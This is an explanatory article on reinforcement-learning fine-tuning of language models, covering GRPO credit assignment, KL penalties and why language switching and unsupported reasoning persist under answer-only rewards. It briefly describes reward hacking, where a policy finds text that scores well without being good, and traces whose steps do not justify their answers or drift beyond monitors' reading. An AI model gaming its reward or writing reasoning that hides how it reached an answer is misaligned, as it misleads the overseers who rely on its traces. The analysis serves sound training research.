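# Language switching and unsupported reasoning in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models: causes, KL penalties and restricted exploration

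## How reinforcement learning trains a language model token by token

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers, without first imitating human-written solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one response.

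In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When developers fine-tune a language model this way, auditors are usually interested in the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its final answer. Two faults can appear in the trace. Language switching, or language mixing, is a change of natural language within a response, or away from the language of the prompt. Unsupported reasoning is a trace whose steps do not justify the answer that follows, even if the answer is right. Both faults can survive training that rewards only the answer because of how the update affects individual words.

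### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can use. This list is long because it has to serve every language and programming language the model handles. Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model that covers 201 languages and dialects, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, including some padding, according to its developer, Qwen. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, whose vocabulary has 128,815 entries by the count of Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Solar Open Technical Report*. They explain that a larger vocabulary packs the same text into fewer tokens but enlarges the table in which the model stores a row of numbers for each token. Above 100 billion parameters that increase becomes negligible, so large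 models tend towards large vocabularies.

English and Chinese tokens stand in the same list. At each position the model computes a number for every token in it, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{V}} \exp(q_\theta(s,b))}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a candidate for the next token, $q_\theta(s,a)$ is its logit, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The result is the next-token distribution.

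A toy vocabulary has three tokens: "so", "therefore" and "所以" (Chinese for "so"), with logits of 4.09, 3.66 and 0. Their exponentials are about 59.7, 38.9 and 1, so softmax gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability. A token with a 1% chance at each of 100 positions has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The probabilities must sum to one, so an update cannot raise one without lowering others.

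*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes text generation in standard reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token, so all the randomness comes from the model. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. A policy that may sample any token in the vocabulary at every position is called a full-vocabulary policy, and this is the ordinary case.

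### Imitating text and sampling it

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first step after pre-training. Developers collect prompts together with good responses, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses, given the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning, every position in a demonstration has a target token. If the demonstrations are entirely in English, every position trains the model to favor an English token over a Chinese one.

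DeepSeek left this step out for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, adds that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model could usefully learn.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text, because the model generates the text it is trained on. The model computes a distribution over the next token, samples a token from it, appends that token to the text, and repeats until it samples an end token or reaches a length limit. The complete response is called a rollout. In each training step of R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens, raised to 65,536 later in training.

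### A reward that arrives at the end

Each rollout then receives a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the earlier method, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. It can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or run a set of tests on code.

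The rewards for R1-Zero had this form, with one addition. A format reward, which carried the same weight as the accuracy reward, went to responses that enclosed the reasoning in the designated tags. Neither reward depended on the language of the reasoning or on whether one step followed from another. (DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency when it trained the successor model, DeepSeek-R1.)

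The checker grades only the final answer because it can compare that answer with a stored one. A half-finished derivation has no such reference, so a person or another model would have to judge it. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that grade individual steps, because its researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the policy finds text that scores well without being good. A mechanical check on the answer is harder to exploit but gives very little information. The checker returns a single number for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, each of which the model had to choose.

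### From one number to an update for every token

The policy gradient turns that number into a change of the parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its most common estimator, which for a batch of $N$ sampled tokens is

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the sampled token $a_t$ more probable after the text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. The update makes the token more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The average runs over all sampled tokens. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same kind of gradient, but with every advantage set to 1 and with tokens from the demonstrations instead of the model.

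Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), proposed by Schulman and colleagues, usually obtains the baseline from a value model, another network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so using one for long reasoning takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also difficult to predict during long reasoning. According to the *Nature* supplement, a model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward.

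*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy answers one question eight times and two of the answers are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

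These values follow the convention of *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the size of the group. Some software divides by one less than that, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. According to *OR Else* (2026), the quality of the estimate partly depends on this convention, the group size and the diversity of the rewards. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all the advantages are 0 and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

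The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also increases the advantages when almost all answers in a group are correct or almost all are wrong, because the deviation is then small. If one rollout out of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. A rare success on a hard question therefore moves the policy further per token than a success on a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, where the advantage is +1.

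The formula has no index for token position. When the reward comes only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses this form, with rewards of 1 and 0 from a verifier. In the example, every token of a correct 600-token rollout gets +1.73, including those in the decisive step, in a false start that the model later abandoned, and in a Chinese connective in an English sentence. Every token of a wrong rollout gets −0.58, including those in any sound steps.

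This uniformity comes from the reward, not from the comparison within a group. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process supervision, in which another model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after that token, so tokens in different steps can have different advantages. This version needs the kind of step-grading model that DeepSeek later avoided for R1-Zero.

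PPO and GRPO both use clipping because trainers often make several updates on the same batch of rollouts, and the policy moves away from the version that produced them. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio between a token's new and old probability outside the range $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that this limits the incentive but does not bound the ratio itself. Schulman and colleagues suggest an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, but in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek set it to 10, so that the ratio could reach 11 before clipping took effect, because lower values had cut off the gradient for many tokens. Clipping compares the policy only with the recent version that produced the rollouts, so it does not measure how far the policy has moved from the original model, which can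 be a long way after thousands of steps.

### KL divergence and the regularised objective

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{V}} P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

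The three-token vocabulary shows by how much. Let the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training measures divergence, keep the probabilities 60%, 39% and 1%. Suppose that training has moved the policy to 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the tokens contribute as follows:

| Token | Reference | Policy | Term in KL(policy ‖ reference) | Term in KL(reference ‖ policy) |
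|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| therefore | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| 所以 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

For the same shift, KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.43 and KL(reference ‖ policy) is 0.18. The first weights each token by the policy's probability, so it is large when the policy often writes something that the reference model would rarely write. The term for the Chinese token, now twenty times as probable as before, is larger than the total because the other terms sum to a negative number. KL(reference ‖ policy) weights each token by the reference model's probability, so it is large when the policy has almost stopped writing something that the reference model writes often. A token that the reference model hardly uses adds little to it.

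The names for the two directions of KL divergence depend on which distribution counts as the target. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, treats supervised fine-tuning as the forward case because minimising its loss is the same as minimising KL(data ‖ policy), which requires the policy to give some probability to everything in the data. The penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL, with the policy as the first argument. It is an expectation under the policy, so a trainer can estimate it from existing rollouts by scoring the sampled tokens with both the policy and the reference model.

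With a KL penalty, the objective for prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ from the policy becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence here is between distributions over whole responses instead of single tokens. The objective has an exact optimum, which the section on what a KL penalty does works out. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, and the model mixed languages with that penalty in place.

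## How a reward for the answer changes the words that lead to it

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but how much that advantage changes a token's probability depends on how probable the token already was.

### The update to one logit

Let $q_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at one position, $\pi_v$ its probability, and $a$ the token that the policy sampled there. By the definition of softmax,

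$$\log \pi_a = q_a - \log \sum_b \exp(q_b)$$

The logit $q_a$ occurs in both terms. The first has derivative 1 and the second has derivative $\pi_a$, so the total is $1-\pi_a$. The logit of any other token occurs only in the second term, which gives $-\pi_v$. The policy gradient multiplies these derivatives by the advantage $A$, so a small step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta q_v = \begin{cases} \eta A\,(1-\pi_v) & \text{if } v = a \\ -\eta A\,\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq a \end{cases}$$

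*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the same update for GRPO where clipping is inactive. The changes at a position always sum to zero.

Suppose that at one position in an English solution, an English word has a probability of 0.90 and ten other words, including its Chinese equivalent, have 0.01 each. The table shows the logit changes for a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice but makes the numbers easy to read. The last column gives the probability of the Chinese word after a step of size 0.1.

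| Sampled word | Advantage | English logit | Chinese logit | Each other logit | Chinese word, from 1.00% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +1 | −0.90 | +0.99 | −0.01 | 1.20% |
| English | +1 | +0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99% |
| Chinese | −1 | +0.90 | −0.99 | +0.01 | 0.84% |
| English | −1 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 1.01% |

One reward raises the Chinese word's logit by 0.99 and the English word's by only 0.10, because the English word is already close to certain. But the policy draws the Chinese word only about once in 100 visits. If every sample had an advantage of 1, the gain of 0.99 from that draw would be canceled by losses of 0.01 from each of the other 99.

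### Penalties and the words the model did not write

A negative advantage reverses every sign. The sampled word loses, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's probability.

When a wrong rollout contains the Chinese word, the English logit therefore rises by 0.90 per unit of step size, and the other nine by 0.01 each. With a step size of 0.1, the English word's probability rises from 90% to 90.9%, while the combined probability of the other nine falls from 9% to 8.3%, although the model wrote none of them. *SPS* (2026) uses the term "squeezing" for this effect, in which penalties on improbable text concentrate probability on whatever was already most likely.

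When a wrong rollout contains the English word, the Chinese word gains a little probability even though it did not appear. It gains less if another English word is also common at that position. In the three-token vocabulary of the previous section, penalizing "so" (60%) with a step of 0.1 lowers its probability by 1.89 percentage points, while "therefore" (39%) gains 1.88 and 所以 (1%) gains 0.01. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a few tokens share nearly all the probability, most of what a penalized one loses goes to the others in that group. This makes penalties on ordinary English words an unlikely cause of Chinese ones, as long as the model has other English words to use.

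*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that a penalty at an uncertain position can remove a wrong branch, but that a penalty on routine words in a failed rollout adds noise and may degrade the model's language without correcting the mistake. An entropy bonus is a training term that rewards an even spread of probability. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), it makes confidently correct tokens less likely and can promote implausible ones merely because they are unlikely.

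### Selection and chance

The table gives the effect of single samples. To find the average update, weight each possible sample by its probability. Let $A_v$ be the average advantage of rollouts that use token $v$ at this position, and $\bar{A} = \sum_b \pi_b A_b$ the average over all tokens. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q_v] = \eta\left(\pi_v A_v - \pi_v \sum_b \pi_b A_b\right) = \eta\, \pi_v \left(A_v - \bar{A}\right)$$

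Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression for whole responses in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, with rewards in place of advantages. On average, an update raises a word's probability only if the word does better than the alternatives, even when its advantage is positive.

In selection, $A_v$ really is above $\bar{A}$. The odd wording is correlated with success, perhaps because the policy continues more reliably after it, and training raises its probability for as long as the difference lasts. In the other case, the wording has no effect on the answer but appeared in a rollout that succeeded by chance. Its expected update is zero, but each training step uses only a few samples, so the actual update is rarely zero.

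In the group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, the advantages were +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for an incorrect one. If one of the eight contains the Chinese word and the word has no effect on the answer, that rollout has a 1/4 chance of being correct. The word's logit rises by 1.71 if the rollout is correct and falls by 0.57 if it is incorrect. The expected change is zero, but the rollout produces only one of the two changes. Rollouts for the same prompt also diverge after a few words, so usually no other rollout in the group passes through the same position to offset the change.

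On harder problems, fewer correct rollouts share the positive credit. When four rollouts out of eight are correct, an oddity in one of them seldom appears in the other three. A single correct rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and receives all the positive credit, so anything peculiar to its text is rewarded too. GRPO's normalisation keeps the variance of the advantages at 1 in both cases, so the noise is no larger on average, but on the hard problem it takes the form of rare, large increases based on a single text.

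Small groups add to this. Suppose a harmless oddity appears in 10% of both correct and incorrect rollouts. The chance that it appears only in correct rollouts is 10% in a group of 8 with two correct, but 0.5% in a group of 64 with 16 correct.

Real differences in success rate also take many visits to show. If solutions succeed 35% of the time with the Chinese word and 25% without it, the word's average advantage is 0.23. With a step size of 1, its logit gains 0.0023 per visit on average, while the change from a single visit has a standard deviation of 0.11. The average gain grows with the number of visits and the random part with its square root. If the policy otherwise stays fixed, the gain exceeds the standard deviation of the random part after about 2,400 visits to positions like this one. Meanwhile, the reward does not reverse increases that happen by chance, because a word that doesn't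 affect success has an expected update of zero at any probability.

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout in which Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Qwen model, solves a geometry problem in English. The model began an unnecessary table, left a formula unfinished, and wrote several fragments of Korean and the name "Daisy". It then restated the problem and reached the correct answer. The rollout's advantage was 2.6458, which matches a group of eight rollouts with only one correct answer. GRPO would have applied that advantage to every token, reinforcing the Korean fragments as strongly as the solution.

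They also looked for local errors in rewarded rollouts of Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 updates. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, marked the erroneous passages, which contained 1,942 to 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. These counts rely on one model's judgement and are not an error rate, but they show that these errors persist during training.

Lou and colleagues isolated the effect of uniform credit in a synthetic test, where a simple policy had 100,000 possible actions at each step and a few of them earned a reward of 1. They compared giving every step the advantage of the whole sequence, as GRPO does, with giving each step credit for its own reward. Credit by step did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, fewer good actions and smaller groups. The steps in this test were independent, whereas a word in a reasoning trace affects everything after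 it, so the direction of these effects is more likely to hold for language models than their size is.

### How much of the update rare words carry

The absolute logit changes for one sample sum to $2\eta|A|(1-\pi_a)$. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, that is 1.98 for the Chinese word and 0.20 for the English one. In the example, the ten words with a probability of 0.01 appear in 10% of samples but account for just over half of the total change. Positions where the model is almost certain contribute very little.

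At an intermediate training step of DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues found that low-probability tokens were a small part of the samples but accounted for most of the gradient. The effect of training was also concentrated in a small share of tokens. When the researchers let a base model write and replaced about 10% of its tokens with the trained model's choices, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached that of the trained model. They made the replacements where training had most reduced the probability of the base model's token. The tokens whose probability training had raised most included ordinary problem-solving words such as "combine", "simplify", "wait" and "step". This suggests that training selects for at least some rare words.

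The derivation so far treats each position separately. But a language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update for one token also changes the logits of others. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the size of a token's gradient at any layer lies between two bounds proportional to $1-\pi_a$, provided that no layer shrinks or stretches its input without limit. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles and updated it using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same pattern as under the full update. The probabilities of likely tokens changed more than when the update used only likely tokens.

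In a full training step, slightly under half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more probable, although the reward was supposed to raise all of them. A Korean fragment that is rewarded by chance can therefore disturb good English text elsewhere in the batch, as well as becoming more likely itself.

### Whether to weaken or strengthen the credit for rare words

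Huang and colleagues tested whether rare words are mostly noise, in which case leaving them out should help. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a share $p$ of the probability. Performance dropped substantially even at $p = 0.95$, and it fell further as they lowered $p$. The filter also changes which rollouts the model produces, so the drop may come from lost solutions as well as from missing gradients.

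In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) left sampling unchanged but removed the gradients from tokens with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 18.5% to 16.2%. The filter also removed very likely tokens, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing rare ones, but both experiments are evidence against a fixed cut-off.

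The alternative is to keep rare tokens and change the size of their updates. Yang and colleagues weaken the update for unlikely tokens by multiplying each advantage by $\alpha\pi_a + 1 - \alpha$, where $\pi_a$ is the token's probability. Huang and colleagues strengthen it by using a factor of $1 + \alpha(1-\pi_a)$ instead.

Two other rules account for the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \log \pi_v$. A token with a probability of 1% is more suspicious when the model has only one likely option than when it has many. Lou and colleagues reduce a token's positive credit if its probability is below $0.01\,e^{-H}$, with larger reductions for rarer tokens, up to 90%. They leave penalties unchanged. Lv and colleagues calculate $1 + \log \pi_a / H$ and drop any token whose result is below −6 or above a limit between 0.8 and 0.95.

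The entropy in the example is 0.56. The next table shows the effect of each rule on a rewarded rollout at that position, and adds a stray fragment with probability 0.001. The settings are the ones Yang and colleagues used for logic puzzles ($\alpha = 0.3$), Huang and colleagues used for Qwen2.5 ($\alpha = 0.2$), and Lv and colleagues used for the 3B model (an upper limit of 0.9).

| Rule | English word, 0.90 | Chinese word, 0.01 | Stray fragment, 0.001 |
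|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Lou and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Lv and colleagues | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree about the Chinese word, and each paper reports better accuracy with its own. Yang and colleagues had their largest gain on the logic puzzles, where their reweighting and a second method, which updates unlikely tokens before likely ones, together improved a 3B model by 46.2% relative to GRPO. In mathematics the reweighting added only about one percentage point, and later tests by others found no more than that:

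- In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO averaged 42.1% on three competition tests. Weakening rare tokens gave 43.1% and strengthening them gave 43.8%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts went from 57.9% to 53.6% with weakening and to 62.3% with strengthening. The weakened run also used a tighter clipping limit, because the usual one made it unstable, so the comparison is not clean.
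- Lou and colleagues found that Yang and colleagues' reweighting added between 0.2 and 1.1 points to GRPO on three models.
- Lv and colleagues found that it cost between 0.2 and 0.3 points, also on three models.

Context-dependent rules did better in the papers that proposed them. Lou and colleagues' method raised the average over eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points on four models, with three runs each, although it reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in rewarded rollouts. In ablations on the 1.7B model, the full method scored 31.7%. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount gave 27.0%, so the choice of tokens matters. Removing all credit from the flagged tokens gave 29.1%, which suggests that some of them were useful. *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) had proposed silencing rare spurious tokens entirely, but this helped less than partial reduction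 on all three models on which Lou and colleagues compared the two.

Lv and colleagues gained 2.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO. On the 3B model the gain vanished when they stopped excluding the rarest tokens. Luo and colleagues, on the other hand, increase the credit of the most surprising tokens in rewarded rollouts whenever entropy falls below a target, and report average accuracy 4% to 8% higher than DAPO and other baselines on AIME 2024 and 2025. Their reason is that likely tokens are in the majority in rewarded rollouts, so uniform credit keeps sharpening the distribution until the model stops exploring. These results can all hold if the useful rare words are mostly less extreme than the noise. No single threshold separates the two, however, as the opposite treatment of the Chinese word in the table shows. (Lp-Reg, which protects some rare tokens, and vocabulary pruning belong with the methods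 that restrict sampling, in a later section.)

Accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a method prevents language switching, because a method can raise it by stabilizing the updates in general and still leave foreign words in the traces. Lou and colleagues' threshold can never exceed 1%, since $e^{-H}$ is at most 1. It catches Korean fragments that the model would hardly ever write, but a fluent Chinese connective keeps its full credit once its probability reaches 1%.

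## When the language of the reasoning drifts

Selection and chance can each make an odd word more common. When enough words change, the whole trace moves away from ordinary human usage, which researchers call language drift. Language switching may be one form of it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, preprint, October 2026) examines how far the drift can go under RLVR and whether a developer can limit it without giving up reward.

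### How far each kind of training can drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a language model as a distribution $\pi$ over pairs of a trace and an answer, given a prompt $x$. They compare it with $P_{\text{HL}}$, the distribution of the traces and answers that people would write. The language drift of the model is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

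Nobody can compute $P_{\text{HL}}$, but the proofs only need it to be fixed and to give every possible trace and answer some probability.

The first theorem states that RLVR puts no upper limit on this divergence. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but always after the trace that people would be least likely to write. If we mix the starting model with this one and keep increasing the second model's share, expected reward never falls, because the second model is always correct. But the probability of every trace that people would normally write approaches zero, so the divergence grows without limit.

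In the proof, a training run is any sequence of models whose reward never decreases, even a single jump from one model to a very different one. The proof therefore shows that rewarding the answer does not rule out extreme drift, but it does not show whether gradient updates ever produce such drift. The paper also states that RLVR permits drift but does not in itself cause it.

For supervised fine-tuning, the second theorem gives a finite bound on how far the model can drift from human language. It defines a training run as any sequence of models whose average loss on the demonstrations never rises. If a model almost stopped producing some text found in the demonstrations, its loss on that text would be very large. Because the average loss cannot rise, the model can move only a limited distance from the demonstrations, which are themselves a fixed distance from human language.

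The bound can still be too large to be useful, because it contains the largest ratio, over all possible responses, of the probability that people would write a response to its probability under the demonstrations. If each token of a 100-token response is twice as probable in human text as in the demonstrations, the largest ratio is at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Demonstrations in strange language would also teach the model strange language. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

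### Whether a cap on drift caps the reward

The third theorem, which has the most direct consequence for developers, states that for any cap on language drift, the best model under some looser cap has a higher expected reward. The model with the highest reward puts all its probability on the correct answer. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so this model gives zero probability to things people write. Its drift is therefore infinite, which exceeds any cap. Mixing a little of it into the best model under the cap raises the expected reward. The mixture must exceed the cap, because the capped model was already the best one within it.

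Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep traces close to human language without harming performance, but their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces. Suppose a model writes each trace with the same probability as people do, and people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, whichever trace they wrote. The table shows the model's drift as only its accuracy changes. Drift is in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

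| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.78 |
| 99.9% | 1.46 |
| 99.99% | 2.15 |

The wording is identical in every row, so confidence in the correct answer is enough to raise the drift. The table also shows how small the loss from a cap may be, since a cap of 2.15 nats would lose this model one correct answer in 10,000. The theorem guarantees that the loss is above zero, and the authors say they have not established how steeply reward rises with drift.

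The direction of the divergence matters too. With the human distribution as its first argument, the divergence is not very sensitive to strange text that the model has added. A model that writes exactly like people in half its responses and produces gibberish in the other half has a drift of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is less than the drift of the fluent model with 99% accuracy.

The authors anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a task most people fail, most human traces lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing those traces but followed them with correct answers, the meaning of its words would have drifted even though the text looked the same. The traces would also be unsupported reasoning.

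This is right for a model whose traces stay the same, but a model can also improve by writing sound traces more often. Suppose 70% of human traces are sound and lead to the correct answer, and the model copies these traces word for word 99% of the time. Its drift is again 0.78 nats, although every word has kept its meaning. If people solved the problem only 1% of the time and the model copied their correct solutions 99% of the time, its drift would be 4.5 nats, even though the solutions were in plain language. The third theorem therefore applies to any model that outperforms people. It doesn't show that a limit on wording alone would reduce reward. Showing that would require a measure of drift that holds correctness fixed.

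### The experiment on grade-school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller also compared the two kinds of training in practice. They trained the base models Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with written solutions. They ran supervised fine-tuning and DAPO separately on each model, with five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all.

They measured legibility as a substitute for drift. They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to nine-tenths of its length, and showed each piece to three small instruction-tuned models without the question. These readers had to guess the trained model's answer, whether or not it was correct. In a second version, the readers were the other four runs of the same model and method. The table shows the area under the RLVR legibility curve minus the area under the supervised one, so a negative number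 means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, correct on last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Base model, correct on first of several answers | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
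| Legibility to sister runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The paper attributes the pattern to the novelty of the task. The base models kept inventing further questions after answering, and the reward depended on the last answer. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, so roughly two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. On this account, drift is a side effect of finding new behavior, because nothing in the reward prevents the wording from changing while the model searches. The results for sister runs suggest that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction. If so, a model trained on the same data might be a poor monitor.

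Three models and one dataset give this explanation only weak support, because novelty varies here only with the choice of model. The legibility score also depends on where in the trace the decisive calculation comes. In one example about DVD sales, the supervised Llama model multiplies on almost every line, while the RLVR version first restates how many customers there were and how many bought one DVD. A reader who sees only the first half of each trace learns less from the RLVR trace, even though each of its sentences is clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), one of the two papers that the study's design comes from, warns that researchers define legibility inconsistently and that a coherent trace may still leave out steps that only a strong reader can supply.

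The example traces are in English, and their faults are mostly in meaning. In a problem about a $100 grooming session with a 30% discount, the RLVR-trained Llama model called the $100 "the total cost of the dog" and then correctly answered $70. In another, it calculated two fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". The Gemma model trained with supervised fine-tuning also made such errors, reaching a correct answer by stating that 10 − 15 = 5 and 15 − 15 = 5.

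Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models are small, that they found only one suitable dataset, and that the drift they observed is much milder than the illegible text in some frontier models' traces. They did not test the third theorem experimentally. They also leave open whether language switching counts as drift at all, because bilingual people mix languages too. (The next section covers how often models switch.)

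### Why reinforcement learning often stays close to the original model

If the reward permits almost any trace, the training method determines which one the model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Under simplifying assumptions and with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that the policy gradient converges to the policy with the smallest KL(policy ‖ starting model) among policies that always succeed.

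If the model can represent every distribution, we can construct this closest policy by taking the starting model's responses, discarding the failures, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose 1% of responses contain a Chinese word, and these succeed 35% of the time while the others succeed 25% of the time. Discarding the failures raises the share with a Chinese word only to 0.0035/0.2510, or 1.4%, even though those responses succeed more often.

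The average update derived in the previous section favors ordinary wording even more strongly than this ideal does. It is proportional to a response's probability, so among equally successful responses the common ones gain more than the rare ones. But actual updates also contain noise from small groups, which the theorem leaves out and which can spread a rare wording.

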